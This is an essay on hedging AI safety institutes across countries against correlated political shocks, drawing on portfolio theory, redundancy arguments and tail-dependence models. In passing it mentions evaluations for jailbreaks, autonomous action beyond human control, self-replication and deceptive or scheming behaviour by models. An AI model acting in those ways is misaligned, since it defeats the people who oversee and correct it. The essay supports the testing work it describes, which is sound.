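# Spreading AI safety institutions across countries when political risks are correlated

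## AI safety bodies, political shocks and the argument for spreading them across countries

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union sent delegates to the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Each institute answers to one government or, in the EU's case, to the European Commission. An election, a new minister or a budget vote can therefore change its work or end it.

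Jurisdictional hedging is one response to that exposure. It means placing institutions, staff or rules under several governments, so that a political change in one country does not remove them all. An investor buys shares in several companies for a similar reason, and both strategies help little if losses come all at once. The hedge protects safety capacity, meaning the people, tools, access to models, money and legal powers that let a body test AI systems or hold developers to rules.

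### What a safety institute does

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI, leave other AI policy to other departments, and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which involves giving a model tasks to see what it can do and how it behaves. In its early evaluations, the British institute tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or act on their own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could "jailbreak" them, meaning get around their safeguards. The institutes also research better tests, write guidance and technical standards, and exchange results with their counterparts abroad.

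Institutes of this kind depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the British institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release, and that companies can stop cooperating at any time. Araujo and colleagues think government status still probably strengthened the institutes' position in negotiating access, because companies that refused could expect tougher enforcement later.

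The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes legal duties on developers, backed by penalties. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorted the work of the network's members into nine functions and found that only the EU office had a regulatory one. Analysts disagree about whether the AI Office is a safety institute at all. Araujo and colleagues count it as one in many respects, since it has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that it is not. The Commission gave the office its safety-institute duties as an afterthought, and more than 100 days after launch it still had no head for its safety unit. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano,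 a prominent safety researcher, within 74 days.

Nonprofit evaluators do similar tests from outside government. The think tank CEPA cites METR in Berkeley, which specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive and scheming behaviour. Ministers cannot rename these organisations or rewrite their mandates, but the organisations have no state authority, and developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

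A developer's own safety team has the best access, and the company can act on its findings the same day. But the company also sets its own standard, judges whether it has met it, and can close the team. In mid-2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Rost notes that this triggered no accountability mechanism.

### Where safety capacity stood at the end of 2024

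The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the international network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. Their institutions were at very different stages. In autumn 2024, Araujo and colleagues, CSIS and the Centre for Future Generations described them as follows.

| Member | Body and its home | Position in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
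| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing models before and after release; the only institute with substantial published evaluations |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commitments from leading developers to cooperate on tests; draft guidance on misuse |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act; building a safety unit |
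| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Standards and evaluation methods; no research and development of its own |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Testing and research on safe model design |
| South Korea | Institute within a state electronics research body | Hiring and setting priorities |
| France | Evaluation programme of two public research institutions | Developing tests and testing infrastructure |
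| Canada | Planned AI safety institute | Government pledge of C$50 million |
| Australia, Kenya | No declared institute | Members of the network |

There were ten members, but frontier tests were mostly designed and run in London and Washington. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU, Japan and Canada to depend on partnership with the British and American institutes for any frontier evaluation. Nonprofits did not offset this concentration, because they cluster in the same two countries. An online essay, *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places where most of the field's talent lives.

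Both leading institutes also had weak legal foundations. A ministerial decision created the British one without legislation. The American one relied on a yearly appropriation for funding, and Congress had not written it into law. Haven (2024), in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, observed that the San Francisco meeting took place two weeks after the election of a president who had promised to revoke the executive order behind the host institute. The delegates discussed the risk that new leadership could lead the United States to act alone, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*.

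### Political shocks and how bad they can be

A political shock is a change of government or policy that sharply reduces or redirects safety capacity in a country. Shocks differ a great deal in severity, and five grades cover most of the range:

1. **A new name.** The government relabels the body, and its staff, tools and budget carry on. The British and American institutes both received new names in 2025, along with other changes.
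2. **A narrower mandate.** The government strikes subjects off the list. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites the British institute's announcement that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, after a pledge in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.
3. **Lost independence.** Officials outside the body start to decide what it tests, publishes or looks for. One step in this direction came in March 2025, when NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them and to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", an episode that German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts.
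4. **Budget cuts.** Specialists leave and computing power goes with them. A later government can restore the money faster than it can rebuild the team.
5. **Abolition.** The body closes or the rule disappears. Rules can go very quickly: in January 2025, the month of his return to office, President Trump revoked the executive orders that had set federal AI safety requirements.

Renaming an institute does not by itself meet the definition of a shock. It is on the scale because it tends to accompany more serious changes, and because outside observers can see a new name even when they cannot see those changes. The order of the grades is only approximate. A well-funded institute that publishes whatever ministers want could do more harm than an independent one with half the staff, because companies and allies might still trust what it publishes.

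The case for hedging across countries also depends on what counts as a shock. If a change of name counts, Britain and the United States suffered shocks within four months of each other in 2025, but Britain's looks much smaller if only losses of staff and money count. Its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports more than 100 technical staff, whereas Araujo and colleagues found "dozens of researchers" in 2024.

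Political shocks can also fade. *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (Axios, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration had begun by scrapping its predecessor's AI strategy but now faced the safety questions its allies had worked on for years, as a deadline for American rules approached.

### The four premises

The argument for jurisdictional hedging needs four claims to hold together. Each has a serious objection.

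1. **Politics can take away the safety capacity that sits in one country.** The objection is that the American institute lost its name and its original mission in 2025 but kept working, and the United States stayed in the network, so the loss may be smaller than the argument assumes.
2. **Losses in different countries are sufficiently independent.** Kraus's evidence points the other way: a retreat from safety across the G7, NATO, Britain, the EU and the United States, much of it within a few months and with shared causes.
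3. **Capacity elsewhere can do the same work without the part that is gone.** Against this, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that in all three of the network's published joint tests the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.
4. **The protection is worth the cost of duplication.** Skilled evaluators and money are scarce, and a main attraction of the network for CSIS was that it would let governments stop duplicating one another's research.

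The claim that politics can take capacity away is the best supported, at least in its mild form. Rost counts two shifts in the British institute's mandate in its first 15 months and concludes that nothing would replace it if it failed or lost political support. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, likewise treats the institutes' influence as dependent on two things, political backing and industry cooperation. The evidence for the more severe forms is weaker, since the 2025 changes redirected the two leading institutes but closed neither.

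Whether political risks in two countries are independent depends on their correlation, the degree to which shocks in the two tend to occur together. Correlation runs from -1 (a shock in one country goes with calm in the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always coincide). A common shock, one event or trend that hits several countries at the same time, raises it. Kraus names several candidates, with the Trump administration's influence first, followed by geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing commercial success. American pressure cannot explain everything, however. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, and Kraus links its turn to the rise of the French AI company Mistral. Any country with a promising AI company of its own could acquire the same motive, so even domestic motives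 could weaken the hedge.

The joint tests also give some reason to think that members can substitute for one another. The United States took no part in the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led it, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office all ran the tests or variations of them. Australia ran independent tests in both the second and third exercises. So several members can do the testing. It is less clear whether they could replace the American institute's relationships with developers, because almost all the companies building the most powerful models in 2024 were American, and companies choose whom to give access.

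A British or Japanese institute can stand in for an American one only if American companies keep cooperating with it, and an American government hostile to foreign testing could discourage them from doing so. The foreign institute would then fail as a backup when it was needed, for the same reason the American one had failed.

There is a similar tension between substitution and cost, because a network that hedges against losing members needs some of the duplication that an efficient network would remove. CSIS suggested that the network might use each member's comparative advantage, with the more mature institutes taking on more and others contributing in specialised ways. That would save money, but if a specialist dropped out, no other member would have kept up its skill.

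### Who has argued for and against

Little has been written on hedging against political loss. No published work seems to set out the whole argument, and most of what exists addresses related questions.

Rost comes nearest in principle, by making redundancy and resistance to single points of failure part of the test for a resilient institution. Rost rates the EU's many-layered system "adequate" on that test and the British institute only "strained", although most of the EU bodies were not yet working. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues directly for geographic spread, but its reasons are that experienced professionals often cannot move to San Francisco and that people in a field concentrated in one place start to think alike. The essay also lists drawbacks: good organisers have better uses for their time, a hub needs a local community before it can grow one, offices are expensive,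 and people do better work near others in the same field. It does not discuss political risk as a reason for or against spreading out.

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the sharpest case against spreading safety bodies across countries. Leicht argues that middle powers (countries other than the United States and China) cannot steer how those two develop frontier AI, and that trying to do so uses up limited talent and funding and damages the safety movement's standing in Washington. This is a stronger objection to rules meant to bind American developers from abroad than to a testing team in London or Tokyo, which could still help its own government prepare for misuse. Leicht wants safety advocates in middle powers to do more of this domestic work.

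Franklin (2026) is more hopeful about the same geopolitical shift, arguing that the rift between the United States and Europe gives middle powers more room to press for cooperation on AI safety, including with China. If so, a US retreat from AI safety could strengthen the work elsewhere, and political risks would be less correlated across countries than the events of 2025 suggest. Franklin admits that the argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope".

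Others would rather protect the bodies where they are. Haven advised the network to adapt to the incoming administration by concentrating on catastrophic risks, playing down bias and fairness, and sharing test methods instead of setting constraints. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies instead asked Congress to put the American institute into law before the end of the year. They were asking for insulation, meaning rules on funding, appointments and legal status that make it hard for any one government to redirect a body.

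## How spreading reduces risk, and how correlation limits it

Portfolio theory, the branch of finance that deals with combining investments, has a formula for how much spreading reduces risk, given the correlation between holdings. The formula also applies to countries, so it can help determine whether losses in different countries are independent enough for a hedge.

### The variance formula

Suppose that n countries hold equal shares of the world's safety capacity. Over some period, such as a four-year electoral term, each country loses a fraction of its share, anywhere from nothing to everything. The variance of that fraction, σ², is its average squared distance from its expected value, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. For simplicity, assume that σ² is the same in every country and that the losses of any two countries have the same correlation, r.

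The world's loss is then the average of the n national losses. To get the variance of a sum, one adds up the variance of each country and the covariance of each ordered pair of countries. There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Taking the average divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average loss = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

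Giller (2024) derives the same result for shares in *Isotropic Correlation Models for the Cross-Section of Equity Returns*. If r is 0, the variance is σ²/n, so ten countries have a tenth of the variance of one. If r is 1, spreading does not reduce the variance, which stays at σ² however many countries take part.

The same expression can be written as rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. The first term is the risk the countries share, which stays the same however many join. The second is the risk specific to each country, which shrinks towards zero as more join. Wharton's *Portfolio Variance with Many Risky Assets* similarly splits the risk of American shares into a part that follows the whole market and a part specific to each company. The shared part can be large. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Diversification*, each share has a monthly standard deviation of 10% and the average correlation is 0.4. Holding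 equal amounts of more and more such shares can reduce the portfolio's standard deviation to no lower than 6.3%.

Spreading capacity across countries does not change the expected loss. If every country has a one-in-five chance of abolishing its institute, the expected loss is a fifth of the world's capacity, whether one country holds all of it or ten countries hold a tenth each. Spreading makes total loss rarer and partial loss more common.

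### The effective number of jurisdictions

The effective number of jurisdictions is the number of fully independent countries that would give the same variance as the actual, correlated set. Independent countries numbering m would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for m gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four countries with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. As the number of countries grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at r = 0.5 it stays below two.

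| Countries | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 42 | 42 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | none | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few countries. At r = 0.5, a second country adds 0.33 to the effective number, a third adds 0.17 and a fourth adds 0.1. Four countries cut the standard deviation by 21%, and an unlimited number would cut it by 29%. This favours a few well-chosen countries over a long list, unless r is close to zero.

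The formula assumes that countries hold equal shares of safety capacity, but the actual shares are very unequal. Suppose two countries hold 40% of the capacity each and four others hold 5% each. If their risks are independent, the six countries give about as much protection as three equal, independent ones. At r = 0.5 they give as much as 1.5, compared with 1.7 for six equal countries. Concentration in London and Washington therefore reduces protection a lot if political risks are independent across countries, and fairly little if they are correlated.

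The same arithmetic applies to institutes' findings. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose errors are related and found that they are only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources. The upper bounds on that number "tend to be remarkably low". Two institutes that run the same tests on the same model may make the same mistakes, so the second institute's results add less information than they seem to.

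### How much political risk countries share

The best available estimate of r for politics comes from finance. In *Political Risk Everywhere* (2025), Gala, Pagliardi, Shaliastovich and Zenios studied the ratings that the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), a commercial service for investors, gave 42 developed and emerging markets from 1992 to 2019. They found that one common factor explains more than half of the variation in the ratings, according to Bruegel's *The growing impact of political risk on financial markets* (2026), a summary that Gala co-wrote.

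If every pair of countries has the same correlation r, the share of variation explained by the common factor gives the effective number of independent countries. Giller shows that for n countries this share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is the reciprocal of the effective number. A factor that explains half of the variation therefore means two effective countries, whatever the value of n. For the 42 countries, the factor explains somewhat more than half, which implies a correlation of 0.49 and slightly fewer than two effective countries.

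That is a discouraging result for jurisdictional hedging, but there are several reasons not to apply it directly to safety institutes.

Slow trends can inflate the correlation between two countries' ratings. If both ratings drift in the same direction for 27 years, they will show a high correlation even if no single event ever hits both countries. A hedge protects against sudden shocks, and a shared drift is weak evidence that such shocks would hit both countries at once.

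The ratings are also uncertain. Bruegel compared six measures of political risk, including ICRG, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. The average across countries was at most 0.25. The raters disagreed most when ratings were changing most, which is when a hedge is needed. Another rater's figures might give a different common factor.

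The most serious problem is that none of the ratings measures AI policy. ICRG covers twelve subjects, including corruption, law and order, ethnic tensions and the role of the military in politics. A minister could strip a safety institute of its independence without changing any of these ratings. The true correlation for AI policy could be lower than 0.49, because the subject is small and officials in each country have their own ideas about it. It could also be higher, because the same few developers lobby everywhere and most of the countries with institutes are allies of the United States.

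Equal correlation is also a simplification. A common factor can raise risk in some countries while lowering it in others, or move risk in the same direction everywhere, and the share of variation it explains can be the same either way. Spreading institutions across countries that respond in opposite directions reduces risk much more than the effective number of two would imply.

Market prices provide separate evidence that part of political risk is shared across countries. Gala, Pagliardi and Zenios (2023), in *Global political risk and international stock returns*, found that investors earn extra returns for holding shares in politically risky countries, and traced those returns to a global political factor. If political risk were specific to each country, as researchers used to assume, investors could remove it by buying shares in many countries and would earn nothing extra for bearing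 it. Bruegel reports that the factor's importance in prices has roughly doubled since the early 2000s. Stock markets are very different from safety institutes, but this evidence does not depend on a shared drift in ratings.

### Choosing countries by their exposure

Protection can still be possible when countries share a risk factor. In *Hedging political risk in international portfolios*, Lotfi, Pagliardi and colleagues (2025) used returns from 22 developed and 20 emerging markets between 1999 and 2019 to estimate each country's political beta, meaning how strongly its share prices respond to the global political factor after accounting for general market movements. They then looked for the best mix of countries whose political betas cancel out.

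For American investors, diversifying abroad added political risk. An index of US shares alone had almost no exposure to the global factor, with a beta of −0.01, while an equal split across all the markets had a beta of 0.12 and the mix with the best ratio of return to risk had 0.23. The hedged portfolios removed this risk and still earned about 2.4 percentage points a year more than the equal split, with smaller extreme losses. Excluding risky countries instead worked less well. Bruegel warns that a portfolio hedged against one kind of political risk can remain heavily exposed to others.

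For safety institutes, this suggests that how each host country would respond to a common shock matters more than the number of hosts. Those responses are hard to measure because even the oldest safety institutes have been through only a few shocks, whereas Lotfi and colleagues had two decades of monthly returns for each country. Anyone choosing host countries would have to judge their exposure from general knowledge, such as how much a government depends on the US government or whether it has a domestic AI company to promote.

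### Diversification, hedging and redundancy

Lotfi and colleagues hedged in the strict sense, while most proposals to spread safety institutes offer only diversification, which is weaker. Diversification combines risks that are only loosely related, so that losses seldom coincide. A hedge is a holding that gains when another loses. MIT Sloan's lecture illustrates the difference with an equal split between shares in General Motors and Motorola. The monthly standard deviation would be 8.0% if the two had a correlation of 1, 5.8% at a correlation of 0 (diversification), and 1.75% at −1 (a hedge). At −1, a slightly different split would remove the risk altogether.

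A large group of countries cannot all offset one another's risks, although two countries or two opposing blocs can. Giller shows that if every pair of holdings has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be below −1/2 for three holdings or −1/3 for four. This minimum rises towards zero as the number of holdings grows.

A hedge for the American institute would be a country whose safety work expands when Washington's shrinks. Franklin hopes for this kind of response, with the rift between the United States and Europe pushing middle powers towards cooperation. Researchers could also provide a hedge by leaving a shrinking institute for one abroad, if it is hiring and can get them visas.

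The idea of redundancy comes from engineering and public administration. Martin Landau, a scholar of government, defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when reformers treated any overlap between agencies as waste. The paper opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot of a plane with a faulty rudder landed safely by using its other features. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are very redundant, and thought governments could be reliable for the same reason. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the paper as saying that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability", so the cost can be modest.

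How much spreading reduces risk depends on how independent the failures are. *Parallel Systems*, by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, as quoted on the website Farnam Street, gives the example of a car with separate brake circuits, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, two circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand. If one leak could drain all three, the extra circuits would add much less.

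Landau had a second reason for duplication, which holds even if political risk is zero. An organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, according to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). This is a strong argument for AI testing, because if ministers press one institute to publish flattering results, a second institute that tests the same model can expose the distortion.

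Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, accept that there is an optimal amount to spend on reliability, and recommend adding redundancy where a single failure could bring down the whole programme, rather than everywhere. In their example, Chrysler stopped keeping stocks of parts to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Some duplication is wasteful, however. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, cite two nearly identical American missiles of the 1950s, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, which both existed because each service wanted its own.

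### Why institutions are not shares

An investor who expects trouble can sell shares within seconds, but a government cannot move a safety institute that quickly, because its value lies in specialists, test methods and agreements with developers that take months or years to build. A country that starts hiring only after a shock abroad has no hedge against that shock. An investor can also buy a little of 42 markets, while the fixed costs of testing make very small institutes poor value.

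Opening an institute in Tokyo might alter Japanese politics, whereas buying Japanese shares does not. The institute gains staff, partner companies and officials who would defend it, but it also becomes a target for politicians who want to make cuts. The risk in each country therefore depends partly on what people set up there.

No one coordinates the full set of AI safety institutions. Each government pays for its own, for its own reasons. Blanken and Lepore describe how this can still produce sensible duplication. The US Marine Corps keeps about 20 squadrons of attack aircraft, even though the Air Force could provide air support, because Marines remember wars in which the other services gave them too little of it. A government that doubts whether the American institute will share its results has the same motive to build its own. These separate decisions give the world some insurance, though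 nobody has chosen the countries for the low correlation between their political risks.

### Three goals

An investor can add up returns across shares because a dollar earned on one is worth as much as a dollar earned on another. The goal is less obvious for safety capacity. Blanken and Lepore sort redundant forces partly by whether the leader can use everything the units produce or needs only the best result. Both situations arise with safety institutions, as does a third in which only a particular unit counts. The table below shows how the effect of spreading depends on which one applies. It assumes that each country has a 20% chance of losing its safety body completely, and that the four-country cases divide the same total capacity equally.

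| Goal | Measure of risk | One country | Four countries, r = 0 | Four countries, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Standard deviation of the share lost | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| At least one survivor | Chance of losing every body | 20% | 0.16% | about 11% |
| One particular body with access | Chance of losing it | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The variance formula applies when the goal is to preserve **total capacity**. The expected loss is 20% in every column, so somebody who values each evaluator equally, wherever they work, gains nothing from spreading. Spreading helps only if losing twice as much capacity is more than twice as bad, for example because the last remaining team is worth far more than the tenth. That seems likely for AI testing, but the benefit at r = 0.5 is modest, and the fixed costs of running four bodies could cancel it.

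Spreading helps most when the goal is to keep at least one body able to test a dangerous model, and which one matters less. Correlation also does the most damage to this goal. If two countries each have a chance q of losing their testing body, and the correlation between those losses is r, the chance of losing both is q² + rq(1 − q). With q at 20%, that is 4% if the losses are independent and 12% if r is 0.5. A second body reduces the chance of losing everything by (1 − r)q(1 − q), so a correlation of 0.5 halves its value. For independent units, Blanken and Lepore show that a second one is worth having if it costs less than q(1 − q) times the value of success. At q = 20%, a government should be willing to pay up to 16% of the value of a working testing body for a second one, or 8% if r is 0.5.

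With more than two countries, the correlation between pairs does not by itself determine the chance of losing every body. The 11% in the table comes from a model in which a common shock removes every body with a probability of one in nine, and each country otherwise faces its own independent 10% risk. Adding a fifth or a tenth country barely changes the result, since the common shock would remove those bodies too. If the four countries instead share a risk level that varies continuously, following a beta distribution, the same pairwise correlation gives about 7%. Both figures are dozens of times the 0.16% for independent countries, so how often extreme losses coincide matters more for this goal than the average correlation does.

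If only one institute has the trust of the leading developers and access to their work, bodies elsewhere can't replace it, and the chance of losing it is 20% however many of them there are. Protecting that institute from political risks, or persuading developers to give a second one access, would reduce the danger more than opening another office.

Some backups depend on more than one government, such as a British institute that needs American goodwill to test American models. Reliability falls quickly when every step has to succeed, and Acquisition Talk calculates that a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. With a 20% risk in each country, the British institute has a 64% chance of continuing to work if the two risks are independent, compared with 80% if it relied on one government alone. At a correlation of r = 0.5, its chance rises to 72%, because the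 two failures coincide more often and there are fewer cases in which at least one occurs.

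## Extreme shocks that hit many countries at once

The correlation between two countries' losses is an average over all political cycles, calm or turbulent. Spreading institutions across countries matters most in the turbulent ones, when a government closes its institute or repeals its rules. Two countries whose politics usually move independently could still suffer such losses together. Statisticians measure this with tail dependence, the probability that one country suffers an extreme shock given that another does, in the limit of ever more extreme shocks.

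### Tail dependence and copulas

Let X and Y be the safety capacity that two countries have left at the end of a political cycle, so that extreme shocks show up as very low values. Pick a small probability u, say 5%. Among the cycles in which X is in its worst 5%, some share will also find Y in its own worst 5%. Lower tail dependence, λ, is the value this share approaches as u shrinks to zero:

λ = limit, as u → 0, of P(Y is in its worst u, given that X is in its worst u)

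If the two countries are independent, the share is simply u, and λ is 0. If they always collapse together, λ is 1.

This definition compares each country only with its own record, so it measures how much their bad times coincide, regardless of how risky each country is. A copula does the same for the whole range of outcomes. It is a function C(u, v) that gives the probability that X is in its worst fraction u of outcomes while Y is in its worst fraction v. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be split into the separate distribution of each variable and a copula that links them. Müller (2026) explains the theorem for students in *An Introduction to Copulas*. In this notation, λ is the limit of C(u, u)/u as u approaches 0.

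The Gaussian copula describes the dependence between variables that follow a joint normal distribution, and it has no tail dependence unless the correlation is exactly 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and X is two standard deviations below its mean. Y will then be one standard deviation below its own mean on average, and the chance that it falls at least as far as X is about 12%. If X is four standard deviations below, Y will be two below on average, and the chance is about 1%. The gap between X and Y's average keeps growing as X falls further, so the chance goes to zero.

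The Student t copula behaves differently because of one extra ingredient. As Haugh (2016), in another *An Introduction to Copulas*, shows, one can build it by drawing normal variables and dividing all of them by the same random number. Now and then that number is close to zero, which pushes every variable to an extreme at once. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, sets how often this happens, with lower values making it more common. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the formula for the tail dependence:

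λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + r)))

Here T(x) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below x. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is 1.29, T is about 0.126 and λ is about 0.25. The table below compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5 for increasingly severe shocks.

| Both shocks at least this rare | Independent | Gaussian copula | Student t copula, ν = 4 |
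|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% of cycles | 20% | 44% | 46% |
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Each cell gives the chance that the second country suffers such a shock, given that the first does. For shocks that occur in one cycle in five, the two copulas give almost the same result. For shocks that occur in one cycle in a hundred, the Student t copula makes a joint loss more than twice as likely as the other does. So the choice of copula matters little for fairly common changes, such as a new name or a narrower mandate, but a lot for rarer events such as abolition.

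Two pairs of countries with the same correlation can have very different chances of collapsing together. Even at a correlation of zero, the Student t copula with four degrees of freedom has a tail dependence of 0.08. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes that no general relation exists between correlation and tail dependence.

Müller partly blames this gap for the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and rating agencies valued bundles of thousands of mortgages with the Gaussian copula, using a single number to describe how defaults were linked. When house prices fell across the whole United States, borrowers in many regions defaulted together, and the models had severely understated the chance of this happening. The mortgages had looked well diversified because they came from different places, and the main argument for an institute network is also that its members are in different places.

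### What happens to stock markets in a crash

The best-known study of joint extremes across countries is Longin and Solnik (2001), *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, which covers the five largest stock markets: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It uses monthly returns from January 1959 to December 1996 (456 months). It applies extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models only the observations beyond a high threshold and needs few assumptions about the rest.

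Longin and Solnik wanted to avoid an error that had misled earlier researchers, who reported that markets become more correlated in volatile periods. Measured correlation can rise in those periods even when the link between markets stays the same. If American and British returns have a constant correlation of 0.50, and the months are split in half by the size of the American move, ignoring its direction, the correlation is 0.21 in the calm half and 0.62 in the volatile half. Correlation depends on how large the part of British returns that follows American returns is, relative to the part that does not. Choosing months with big American moves increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

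They calculated the correlation that a normal distribution with constant correlation would produce beyond each threshold, in each direction, and compared the data with it. Under a normal distribution, the correlation between returns that both lie beyond a threshold falls as the threshold rises. If the overall correlation is 0.80, the correlation is 0.48 for returns more than one standard deviation from the average and 0.14 for returns more than four away. A correlation that rises further into the tail therefore departs from the normal pattern.

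That is what they found for losses. The correlation between the American and British markets is 0.52 over all months, 0.68 for months in which returns fell more than ten percentage points below average, and 0.19 for months in which they were more than ten points above average. The average correlation across the four pairs that include the United States is 0.505 for extreme losses and 0.124 for extreme gains, according to their 2000 discussion paper. The difference is statistically significant for Britain, France and Germany, but not for Japan. In the model they used, these averages correspond to a tail dependence of about 0.37 for losses and 0.09 for gains.

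The pattern does not depend on the crash of October 1987, since Britain alone had 29 months with returns below −8%. But the samples are small. The 0.68 figure comes from roughly seven American months, and even the thresholds that Longin and Solnik judged best left only 16 to 25 months of extreme losses per country. *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, by Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, gives some support using a different estimator that avoids the volatility trap. It also found significantly higher correlation in extreme returns.

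If someone picks a turbulent year such as 2025 and observes that several governments changed their AI policy at about the same time, the measured correlation would be high even if the underlying link between those governments had not changed. To show that political shocks cluster more than usual in bad times, one would also have to count the quiet years and estimate how much clustering to expect by chance.

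### A model with one shared shock

Strictly defined, tail dependence requires outcomes on a continuous scale. The common-shock model behind the earlier figure of about 11% for four countries doesn't require them, because in that model each country either keeps its capacity or loses it.

Suppose five countries each have a 20% chance of losing their safety capacity in one political cycle. If these losses are independent, the chance that all five countries lose it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, which is roughly one cycle in 3,000.

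Now suppose that about half of each country's risk comes from one common shock, which has a 10% probability and removes capacity everywhere. To keep the total at 20%, each country also needs an independent risk of its own of 11.1%, because 1 − (0.9 × 0.889) = 0.2. All five lose their capacity if the common shock occurs, or if it does not and all five fail separately:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ = 0.10002, or 10.0%

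The chance of total loss is now more than 300 times higher, though each country is exactly as risky as before. The correlation between any two countries is only 0.44, so it is a poor indicator of this increase. That figure comes from the two-country formula, given that the chance of a given pair both losing capacity is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² = 0.111.

Adding countries barely helps against a common shock, as in the four-country case. Adding countries helps more under the beta model, in which they share a political climate that varies smoothly from cycle to cycle. The table shows the chance that every country loses its capacity.

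| Countries | Independent | Shared climate, r = 0.44 | One common shock, r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 1.2% | 10.0% |

The last two models give the same answer for two countries and differ by a factor of eight for twenty.

The 10% floor assumes that the common shock always removes capacity in every country, which is open to some doubt because real pressure is less uniform. If the same 10% shock has only a 50% chance of removing capacity in each country, independently of the others, and each country's total risk stays at 20%, the chance of losing all five falls to 0.7%. With ten countries it is 0.04%. Adding countries lowers the risk again because each one has an independent chance of keeping its capacity through the shock.

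The chance of total loss also depends heavily on whether every country is exposed to the common shock. If four of the five face the shock as before, and the fifth has the same 20% risk but from purely domestic causes, it falls from 10.0% to 2.0%. Adding five more exposed countries to the original five would have left the chance of total loss at 10.0%.

### Why the numbers for politics are out of reach

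Nobody has the data to estimate tail dependence in political shocks for these models, and nobody will for a long time.

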